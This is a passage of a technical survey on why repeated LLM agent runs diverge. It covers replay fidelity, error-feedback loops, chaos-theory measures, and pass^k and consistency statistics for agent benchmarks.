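A change in a search agent's history can grow if it leads the agent to write a different query, which brings back different pages. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, replayed searches by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The agent could search Wikipedia up to four times and read up to ten passages each time. For each passage the agent had read, the researchers deleted only that passage and let the agent continue from that step. This gave them 23,322 observations, excluding runs that ended in a single turn.

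For one question, the agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. An early passage gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent used the name in its next query and found her party in the results. The early passage led the agent to the answer, even though it was not enough to answer the question by itself.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues scored each deletion by its effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. The median effect was zero on all three measures. Still, 35.7 percent of the passages had a positive combined score but did not help a separate model that saw only the question and that passage. The researchers call these passages bridge evidence.

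It is unclear how many of these passages work like the Lingle passage. Deleting any passage changes the model's input, which can alter its next query even if the passage was irrelevant. Deletions improved answers by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the standard deviation was 0.41, so some deletions improved the answer and others made it worse. Passages that helped the separate model were no more likely to have a positive score than the rest (34 percent compared with 37 percent). This pattern would also appear if many of the effects came from changing the input and had little to do with what the passage said.

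Some evidence supports the proposed mechanism. Names and topics typical of the relevant passages appeared in the agent's next query 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for those found only in irrelevant passages. But the researchers could not confirm that the names carried forward came especially from bridge passages.

### Why a replay can mislead

All these experiments depend on restoring a run to an earlier point, and a restored copy can differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested for such differences without a language model, so that any difference had to come from the environment or the way they saved it. A fixed script used tools that failed at random 5 or 20 percent of the time. They saved the run at 24 states, restored each one, and compared what followed with the original run.

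The restored snapshots matched the saved ones byte for byte, and the restored process used the same random seed. The continuations still diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The snapshot had not recorded how far the run had advanced through its sequence of pseudo-random numbers, so the restored copy was at a different place in the sequence and its tools failed at different moments. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, every continuation matched.

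The usual check, which compares restored copies with one another, would have missed this fault. Five copies restored from the same snapshot matched in all 24 states because they all resumed from the same wrong position. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing a restored run with the original, or with one rebuilt by repeating all the earlier actions.

Comparing final grades would not have revealed the problem either, because the grade never changed even though the runs took different actions. The script retried each failed call, up to ten attempts for each item. With a 20 percent failure rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million. A language model might behave differently, since it reads the failures in its history and could change its plan.

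How much an imperfect replay matters depends on the comparison. If researchers compare success rates over many continuations, the copies do not need to reproduce the chance events of the original run, as long as both groups start from the same state and face the same risks. The summary experiments in AppWorld mostly fit this description. For the 590 points, Min and colleagues rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded actions and checked that the actions matched, but they did not check the resulting states. This probably did little harm, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no mismatches when they reset ten AppWorld tasks and replayed five others. Imperfect replay could affect the document deletions more, because each score depends on how one run differs from another.

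### Errors with and without a message

The environment's responses can also help an agent correct a mistake. If an agent looks up an order number that does not exist, the database returns an error and the agent can try again. But if it looks up another customer's order, the call succeeds, and nothing in the reply shows that it was the wrong order.

In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed both kinds of mistake in a survival game. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each controlled a character in a shared world for seven hours. They gathered food, crafted tools, built shelters and fought monsters.

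The agents nearly always recovered from problems that the game reported. Every character that ran out of food eventually found some and ate. Every agent that got a rejection for trying to build on an invalid site later found a valid one. Recovery could be very slow, though. MiMo V2.6 Pro received 468 such rejections before it succeeded.

The agents did less well when nothing signalled a problem. Five agents finished all 37 pieces of a shelter. The housing guide explained how to fit a door lock, which needed only two units of wood and one of stone. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder fitted one, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on once the counter reached 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents focused while they built, and that these two overlooked the lock because it had no counter of its own.

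This contrast is suggestive but not a controlled comparison. Each model played once, and seven hours allowed many attempts to recover. A missing lock also differs from a rejected building site in more than the lack of an error message, because an agent can keep playing without a lock. A better test would use the same mistake with and without an error message.

### When an error message leads to repetition

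Even a clear error message can fail to correct the agent. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on simulated office tasks. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to make a particular faulty call, then added the call and its error message to the history and measured again. The average probability of the faulty call, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. At temperature zero, the models never wrote the faulty call before the failure was added to the history, but copied it exactly in 19 percent of cases afterwards.

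To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had received the call. This splits the change in the log-probability of the faulty call into two parts:

$$\log p_{\text{after}} - \log p_{\text{before}} = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{message}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{copy}}$ is the change when the history contains the call and the neutral reply, and $\Delta_{\text{message}}$ is the further change when the error message replaces that reply. $\Delta_{\text{copy}}$ accounted for 83 percent of the increase. The error message itself made repetition slightly more likely on the office tasks and slightly less likely in a second test on repairing programs.

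Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks at temperature zero and compared several ways of handling a failed call:

| After a failed call | Failed actions that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and instruct the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Replace the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
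| Keep both and block the exact call | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure from the history made repetition much worse because it restored the input that had produced the faulty call. Without random sampling, the model tended to produce the same call again. A difference in the history can therefore help an agent get out of a loop. Blocking the call reduced repetition, but the model didn't solve more tasks, so it often failed for other reasons.

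The effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, and Gumaan did not test any above 1.7 billion parameters. MiMo, a much newer agent, also kept making failed requests and had 468 rejected, but this does not show that copying was the cause.

### What the agent can undo

Whether a difference lasts depends partly on whether the agent can reverse it. An AppWorld agent that loses a detail in a summary can query the app again, so the loss often adds only a few steps. A character in the survival game can recover from hunger by eating. A support agent can delete a mistaken note from a customer's ticket, but it may be unable to recover a refund that has reached the wrong person's bank account.

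An agent can work around some lasting changes. Crafting in the game permanently uses up materials, but an agent that runs short can usually gather more. The two runs then have different histories but may still end with the same tool. A lasting change can also help the agent. For example, an enemy may stay wounded after knocking the agent's character down, which makes the next fight easier.

Being able to undo a mistake helps only if the agent notices it. The coding agents could have edited their earlier fixes at any time, since changes to files are easy to reverse. But an incomplete fix may cause no visible problem until a later bug depends on it, and by then the agent may not connect the failure with its earlier work.

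Recovery also takes steps, and most agents have a limited number. Min and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to reconstruct what a summary left out and still run out of steps before it finishes. A small loss that would be harmless early in a run could therefore cause a failure near the step limit.

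## Whether agent runs are chaotic in the mathematical sense

Researchers often use terms from chaos theory to describe how small differences between runs grow. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the idea that a tiny disturbance can change the future of a large system. *World Model Science* (2026) applies the idea of "weak chaos" to agents on long tasks. The mathematical definition of chaos requires more than small causes having large effects, and it is unclear whether agents meet it.

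### Sensitive dependence and the Lyapunov exponent

A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if states that start extremely close together end up far apart. In a chaotic system, the gap between them grows exponentially at first. If the starting gap is δ(0), the gap after *t* steps is roughly:

$$\|\delta(t)\| \approx \|\delta(0)\|\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby paths separate. If it is negative, they move closer together.

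Suppose λ is 0.1 per step and two states start one millionth of the maximum distance apart. The gap takes about 138 steps to approach that maximum. Making the starting gap a thousand times smaller adds only 69 steps. This is why better measurements of today's weather extend a forecast only slightly.

A chaotic system has a positive Lyapunov exponent, stays within bounds, and never settles into a repeating cycle. A positive exponent alone is not enough, because two bank balances that earn compound interest also separate exponentially, but they grow without limit.

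To estimate a Lyapunov exponent, researchers need a way to measure the distance between two states, and they must be able to make the starting distance as small as they like. They also need a deterministic rule, so that two runs from exactly the same state stay identical, and a period of growth before the distance reaches its maximum.

### How well an agent fits the definition

There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two states of an agent, so how far apart two runs seem depends on the measure chosen. This was the case with the two runs that booked the same trip in a different order.

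In a chaotic system, even the smallest difference eventually becomes large. This is also hard to test with text, because the smallest possible change to a text is one token. Researchers can instead change the numbers inside the model, which vary almost continuously. But at temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so a change too small to alter which token scores highest at any step has no effect on the text. Every finite run has some changes that small, unless two tokens tie exactly for the highest score.

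Most agents also sample their tokens at random, so two runs can separate even when they start from exactly the same state. Mathematicians can define a Lyapunov exponent for a random system by giving both copies the same random draws. For agents, this would mean using the same seed and making the tools behave identically. Ordinary repeated runs meet neither condition, so their separation includes both the growth of earlier differences and new random ones.

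Finally, the exponent is strictly an average over an infinitely long path, while an agent stops after a limited number of steps. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives a version for a path of *K* steps:

$$\Lambda_K(u_0) = \frac{1}{K} \log \sigma_{\max}\big(DF(u_{K-1}) \cdots DF(u_0)\big)$$

Here *F* is the rule that turns each state *u* into the next, and its derivative *DF* describes how one step stretches or shrinks a tiny gap between two states. $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest stretch over all *K* steps. The formula assumes a smooth rule, but choosing a token or updating a database changes the state abruptly. Farid also points out that the state of a model generating text is the whole text so far, which keeps growing, so the state never repeats. Farid lists measuring this exponent for text generation as an open problem.

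### What happens when a token changes

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tried to estimate an exponent for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model answered open-ended prompts, such as a request to review propulsion systems for interstellar travel, at temperature zero and without tools. They made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, then compared the answers in pairs.

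In about 90 percent of the pairs, both copies produced the same tokens at first. The difference between them stayed in the hidden states, which are the model's internal numbers, and sometimes shrank. Then one copy produced a different token, which became part of its input, and the distance between the copies jumped.

An exponential curve fits this pattern poorly. Jaca and colleagues conclude that the overall exponent can't be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete, so they also measure first-token divergence, which is more robust. They still interpret the results as signs of chaos, partly because the hidden states formed patterns like those of known chaotic systems. The jump is weak evidence of chaos, since any threshold can produce one. Rounding 0.499 and 0.501 to whole numbers turns a gap of 0.002 into a gap of 1 in a single step, without any exponential growth.

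The same pair of answers could also appear to separate gradually or in a sudden step, depending on the distance measure. Comparing the meaning of whole sentences gave smoother curves than comparing hidden states token by token.

In another test, the researchers limited how far back the model could read. With a window of intermediate size, the two copies never diverged, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before any token had changed. From then on, both copies were reading identical text. A hidden difference can therefore cause divergence only if it stays in the window until it changes a token. Most agents keep the full history in the window, at least until the scaffold shortens it.

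Such changes happen where the model scores its top two tokens almost equally. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, had five agents, all running Qwen2.5-7B at temperature zero, discuss health-care financing for 20 rounds. They altered the model's hidden state at one token and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8 percent) where the top two scores had been close. It changed in none of the 2,560 trials where the top token had a clear lead, even though some of those alterations were as large as the hidden state itself. In the cache experiment with tool-using agents, changes also depended on near-ties.

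Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then continued 15 of the altered discussions to the end. The text stayed different in all 15, but the final decision changed in only three. All 16 unaltered control discussions repeated exactly. The researchers chose which discussions to continue, so the three in 15 does not show how often a changed token would alter a decision in ordinary use. They say they are not claiming chaos in the long-run sense. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) reports that committees of models can be unstable even when they run deterministically, but it does not claim a mathematical proof of chaos.

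### A language model loop that does fit

A language model can be part of a chaotic system if the system doesn't select individual tokens. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) built a loop that feeds a blend of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, back into the model. The prompt stays fixed and each new blend replaces the last, so the state never grows. In the standard, non-modular models that Jones tested, the update rule is smooth and deterministic, and two states can be arbitrarily close together.

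The loop either repeated itself or behaved chaotically, with a positive Lyapunov exponent, depending on the temperature and on a fixed shift applied to the model's hidden state. Jones found chaos in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The loop also shows how chaos affects rounding errors. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. With high-precision arithmetic, the two runs separated for 190 of the chaotic loops, at about the time expected from their exponents, and stayed close for 182 of the repeating loops. With a lower precision common in practice, the two runs separated within one or two steps for almost all the loops of both kinds. The rounding differences were so large that there was almost no period of growth to measure.

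These results do not carry over directly to agents. Jones describes ordinary sampled generation, in which the text keeps growing, as a different system. As the temperature approaches zero, the blend becomes a single token. If the prompt is fixed and only that one token is fed back, the loop then has a finite number of possible states and must eventually repeat.

Jones also tested whether chaos in the loop predicts mistakes in ordinary answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loops were chaotic. The gap disappeared once Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems.

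### Loops that settle, wander or amplify

The instruction in a loop can matter more than the model. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model a sentence about music and fed each output back as the next input, 50 times. In one loop, the model had to make the sentence more fluent while keeping its meaning. Successive sentences stayed similar, scoring 0.82 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the same, and the text settled close to the original. In the other loop, the model had to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea. Similarity between successive sentences mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and the text never settled.

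This experiment compared each run with its own past, so it did not measure whether two runs diverge from each other. Two copies could keep changing but produce the same sentences at each step, or each could settle on a different sentence. The loops also had no tools and passed on only the latest sentence, whereas an agent usually keeps its history. The experiment does show that repeated feedback does not always push a text further from where it started.

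Ye and colleagues found that feedback can also make a difference smaller. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. The researchers described the same persona in either a plain or a more descriptive format. Changing the format cut cooperation from 98.2 to 23.0 percent, a drop of 75.2 points, when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other. It shifted cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed strategies.

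The effect was therefore 48.1 points larger when the model played a copy of itself. It was also larger for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 46.2 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 28.7 points), but 8.8 points smaller for DeepSeek V3.2.

Some of the amplification may come from the study's design. The two players were matched, so the new format presumably affected both, but in the games against fixed strategies only one player could read it. Three of those strategies also ignored the other player's moves, which left little room for feedback. A rewritten persona, like a paraphrased question, is also a much larger change than a rounding error. The study shows that interaction can increase or reduce a difference, but it does not measure an exponential rate.

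### Runs that part and rejoin

The evidence suggests that a small difference can change a token when two candidates are nearly tied, and that this change sometimes affects the outcome. This is a weaker claim than saying that agent runs are chaotic. How many runs end up different depends on how often they diverge and how often they converge again.

A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose that at each step, two matching runs part with probability *d*, and two runs that differ rejoin with probability *m*. If *D(t)* is the share of pairs that differ after *t* steps, then:

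$$D(t+1) = D(t)(1-m) + (1-D(t))\,d$$

The first term counts the pairs that already differed and have not rejoined, and the second counts those that have just parted. If all pairs start out matching, the solution is:

$$D(t) = \frac{d}{d+m}\left[1 - (1-d-m)^t\right]$$

The table shows the share of pairs that differ when *d* is 0.05.

| Chance of rejoining per step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps | Long-run level |
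|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 33% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 15% | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The long-run level of separation depends only on the ratio of *m*, the chance of rejoining, to *d*, the chance of parting. With *m* at 0.20, halving *d* lowers the level from 20 to 11 percent, and so does doubling *m*. If runs never rejoin, halving *d* only delays the separation. We cannot tell whether runs rejoin from measurements of when they first diverge, because those measurements don't depend on *m*.

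The value of *m* also depends on what is being compared. A history keeps its earlier tokens, so once two histories differ, they stay different unless the scaffold removes the part that differs. *m* is therefore close to zero for text. Two databases can match again as soon as an agent corrects a mistake or finishes the same actions in a different order.

Rejoining could also explain why late differences in a run are more closely linked to its outcome than early ones. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same tasks by how closely their tool calls followed a standard path. The two groups differed significantly three quarters of the way through a run but not halfway through. The paper attributes this to gradual drift and rules out a single early mistake as the cause. In the toy model, with *m* at 0.20, only 11 percent of the pairs that differ at one step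 stay apart for the next ten, so most early differences would disappear before the end. The averages could also hide a few runs in which an early mistake decided the outcome.

Pairs of real agent runs part and rejoin at varying rates. Two runs that reach the same environment state still have different histories, which may make them more likely to part again. Some actions also cannot be undone. Suppose that one parting in ten is permanent, while the other pairs still rejoin with probability 0.20 per step. The share of pairs that differ then reaches 34 percent after 50 steps and 64 percent after 200, instead of leveling off at 20 percent.

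## Pass-all-k: the chance that every repeated run succeeds

Two runs may part and rejoin many times, but people who rely on an agent mostly care whether it succeeds every time. Pass-all-*k*, written pass^k, is the chance that all *k* runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If *p* is the chance that a single run of a task succeeds, and the runs are independent, then:

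$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}[p^k] \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}[1-(1-p)^k]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks. When *k* is 1, both measures equal the average success rate.

Pass@k suits work that someone can check before using it. Researchers have used it for programs since 2021, because automated tests can pick out a correct program from several attempts. A customer service agent gets only one attempt with each customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work in *τ-bench*. They tested agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A run succeeded if it left the database in the one correct final state and gave the customer all the required information.

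### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then estimate the two measures for that task as:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k:\ \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k:\ 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The estimate of pass^k is the share of those choices that contain only successes.

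Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, and we want to estimate pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and only one of them leaves out both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives 0.8⁸, or 17 percent.

To see which method is better, suppose the true *p* is 0.8, so the true pass^8 is 16.8 percent. The table shows what ten runs could produce.

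| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result | Estimate by counting choices | Estimate by raising to a power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
| **Average over many repetitions** | | **16.8%** | **28.7%** |

Counting choices is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average. But its estimate for a single task is noisy, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Averaging over 500 such tasks would reduce this to about 1.3 points.

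Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates, on average, the chance that all k runs succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the power function curves upward, so lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. Averaging over more tasks does not remove this bias. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this method with five runs per task, so its estimates will tend to be too high.

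The unbiased estimate needs at least *k* runs of every task, which can conflict with measuring average success precisely. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with a fixed total number of runs, average success is measured most precisely by using as many tasks as possible and running each only a few times. A benchmark designed that way has too few runs per task to give an unbiased estimate of pass^8.

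### Why pass^k is usually higher than pass@1 to the power *k*

Two hypothetical agents both succeed in 50 percent of their runs. The steady agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. The coin-flipping agent has a 50 percent chance of solving any task on each run.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-flipping | 50% | 25% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

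Only the coin-flipping agent has a pass^k equal to pass@1 raised to the power *k*. For *k* above 1, pass^k is higher whenever *p* differs between tasks. For example, if *p* is 0.9 on one task and 0.1 on another, pass@1 is 50 percent, but pass^2 is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41 percent. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of an upward-curving function is at least as large as the function of the average:

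$$\mathbb{E}[p^k] \ge (\mathbb{E}[p])^k$$

Real agents fall between these two extremes. The next table includes the 2025 coding models from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and two benchmarks of business tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, in its Thinkingbox benchmark. *BizAgentBench* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the agent reaches the goal without breaking any process or protection rule. The last column is pass@1 raised to the power *k*, which would equal pass^k if every task were equally hard for the agent.

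| Agent | Benchmark | *k* | pass@1 | pass^k | If tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | τ-bench, retail | 8 | 61.2% | just under 25% | 2.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral 2 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | *BizAgentBench* | 3 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Thinkingbox | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
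| Kimi K3 | Thinkingbox | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinkingbox | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | under 0.01% |

Despite the fall from pass@1 to pass^k, every agent in the table repeats its successes far more often than it would if all tasks were equally hard. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on nearly half the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B was closer to the coin-flipping agent, since it succeeded at least once on 89.4 percent of the tasks but every time on only 10.9 percent.

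Suppose eight customers each bring a different request, chosen at random from the retail tasks. GPT-4o's chance of satisfying all eight is 2 percent, as the last column shows, because difficulty varies independently from one request to the next. Its pass^8 of almost 25 percent applies only when all eight customers bring the same request. Pass^k therefore measures how reliably an agent repeats one task, and it overstates the agent's chance of completing a series of different tasks without a failure.

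The same distinction matters for models of how runs unfold. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) represents a run as a Markov chain. The agent moves between states, such as planning and reading a tool's reply, until it succeeds or fails, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. The fitted chain gives the probability of success within any number of steps. If runs are independent, pass@k and pass^k can be calculated from that probability. But if someone fits a single chain to runs from many tasks, every run has the same chance of success, *R*, and the predicted pass^k is $R^k$, which would be too low when tasks differ in difficulty. The paper tested its method on seven controlled sets of traces and left raw trajectories from SWE-bench and τ-bench for future work.

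### Separating inconsistency from difficulty

Pass^1 and pass^2 are enough to separate two kinds of variation. If we score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the outcomes of repeated runs of one task have variance *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − *p*². Averaging this over tasks gives the within-task variance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{within}} = \mathbb{E}[p] - \mathbb{E}[p^2] = \text{pass}^{\wedge}1 - \text{pass}^{\wedge}2$$

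The between-task variance is the variance of *p* itself:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = \mathbb{E}[p^2] - (\mathbb{E}[p])^2 = \text{pass}^{\wedge}2 - (\text{pass}^{\wedge}1)^2$$

Two runs of the same task have different outcomes with a probability of twice the within-task variance.

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests agents on Chinese chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.1 percent on pass^1 and 11.2 percent on pass^2, so its within-task variance was 0.109 and its between-task variance was 0.063. After one success, a second run of the same case succeeded only about half the time.

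The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation is 1 for the steady agent, 0 for the coin-flipping agent and 0.37 for Gemini in the chess test. Mustahsan and colleagues measured it by running agents 64 times on each question. They treat a higher value as a sign of consistency, and recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too.

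Their own results show why this rule can mislead. On the hardest GAIA questions, the intraclass correlation was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, both with web search. But the published variances imply that two runs of GPT-5 disagreed about 19 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's runs seldom disagreed because almost all of them failed, with only 6.6 percent of answers correct. GPT-5's intraclass correlation was higher because its success rate varied much more from question to question.

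The rule can also reject a better agent. On 50 FRAMES questions, which require facts from several documents, GPT-5 had a lower intraclass correlation than GPT-4o (0.496 versus 0.735), but its pass^2, calculated from the same results, was higher (about 69 percent versus 58 percent). Fifty questions are too few for precise figures, but the same problem can arise whenever an agent approaches 100 percent on every task. The differences between tasks then disappear, and the intraclass correlation can fall even as the agent becomes more reliable.

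The value also depends on what researchers compare. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation to measure how much of the variation comes from differences between agent configurations. It subtracts each task's average score before combining tasks, because differences in difficulty would otherwise inflate the result.

### Princeton's measure of consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. This equals $1 - 4\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, so it is another way to express within-task variance. Agents with similar accuracy can have different scores. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, one agent with 50.3 percent accuracy scores 0.55 for outcome consistency, while another with 49.9 percent accuracy scores 0.67.

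An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. The corrected version has a smooth scale, but the score still depends on the number of runs. A coin-flipping agent should score 0, but it would average 0.2 with five runs, because five flips cannot split evenly, and 0.1 with ten.

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues group under four headings: consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability (mainly whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety. They find that accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability over 24 months of model releases. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

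Pass^k may still have improved because, unlike the consistency score, it rewards only success. If the within-task variance stays the same, each percentage point added to pass@1 also adds a point to pass^2. An agent can therefore succeed twice in a row more often without becoming more consistent.

### Recent frontier agents

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, two frontier models resemble the steady and coin-flipping agents. Each model attempted every task five times:

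| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 15 | 9 |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 36 | 47 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is better for someone who can check several attempts and keep the best one, while GPT-6 Astra is better for someone who needs the same task to succeed every time. A ranking by pass@1 would not show this difference.

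A model's average score can also be stable while its results on individual tasks vary widely. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score in this benchmark, varying by about 0.4 points from one round to the next. But it was the least consistent model on individual tasks, with a within-task standard deviation of 16.9 points.

Consistency can also depend on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) divides its analytical tasks into three groups and runs each task three times. In one group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, which means that each task had the same result in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent in that group than in a second one, while GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent in the second. In the third group, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

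Many benchmarks do not publish enough data to calculate pass^k. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can do the work of senior engineers, gives each agent three attempts at each of 60 tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 52.2 percent of attempts passed, but the leaderboard gives no results for individual tasks. Its pass^3 could be anywhere from 14 percent, if all tasks are equally hard, to 52 percent, if it always passes or always fails each task.

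The missing data also make it hard to judge how precise the average is. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average over *M* tasks with *N* runs each:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{MN}$$

Running the same tasks more times reduces only the part of the margin of error that comes from inconsistency between runs. For Fable 5.2, the 95 percent margin of error is about 7 points if all 60 tasks are equally hard, but 12.7 points if the three attempts at each task always have the same result. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

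Training can raise pass@1 and pass^k without enabling an agent to solve many new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on Thinkingbox tasks. Its average success rate rose by 3.9 to 14.5 points across the five business areas, and its pass^k estimates also rose, but its pass@5 and pass@20 did not change significantly. The training seems mainly to have helped the model succeed more consistently on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

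### What makes computer-use agents inconsistent

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) investigated why an agent that can do a task sometimes fails at it. They used OSWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36 percent in all ten.

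In the first experiment, the researchers removed random sampling from three smaller models and made the arithmetic independent of batch size. Pass^3 rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS, but it fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B. All three models still had a lower pass^3 than pass^1, so their outcomes still varied between runs, probably because of small differences in the environment.

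Next, they rewrote the instructions to make the success criteria explicit. They then ran the agents several times, wrote a plan based on what had worked, gave it to the agents and repeated the process. Each cell in the table shows pass^1 followed by pass^3.

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Clarified instructions and a twice-refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6%, 45.4% | 68.1%, 57.6% | 72.5%, 65.1% |
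| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2%, 61.2% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 73.0%, 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8%, 35.7% | 55.5%, 38.2% | 56.3%, 42.4% |

Clearer instructions raised pass^3 for every model, but not always by making the runs more consistent. GPT-5's gap between pass^1 and pass^3 shrank only from 12.2 to 10.5 points, so most of its improvement came from a higher overall success rate. Kimi's gap widened slightly. Giving Kimi a plan barely changed its pass^1 but raised its pass^3 by 4.2 points, which is better evidence of greater consistency. Claude did not benefit from the plans.

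These gains may be larger than users could expect. The researchers used the benchmark's marking scripts to clarify the instructions, and they knew which earlier runs had succeeded when they wrote the plans. A user with an ambiguous request and no answer key would have neither advantage.

### When repeated runs are not independent

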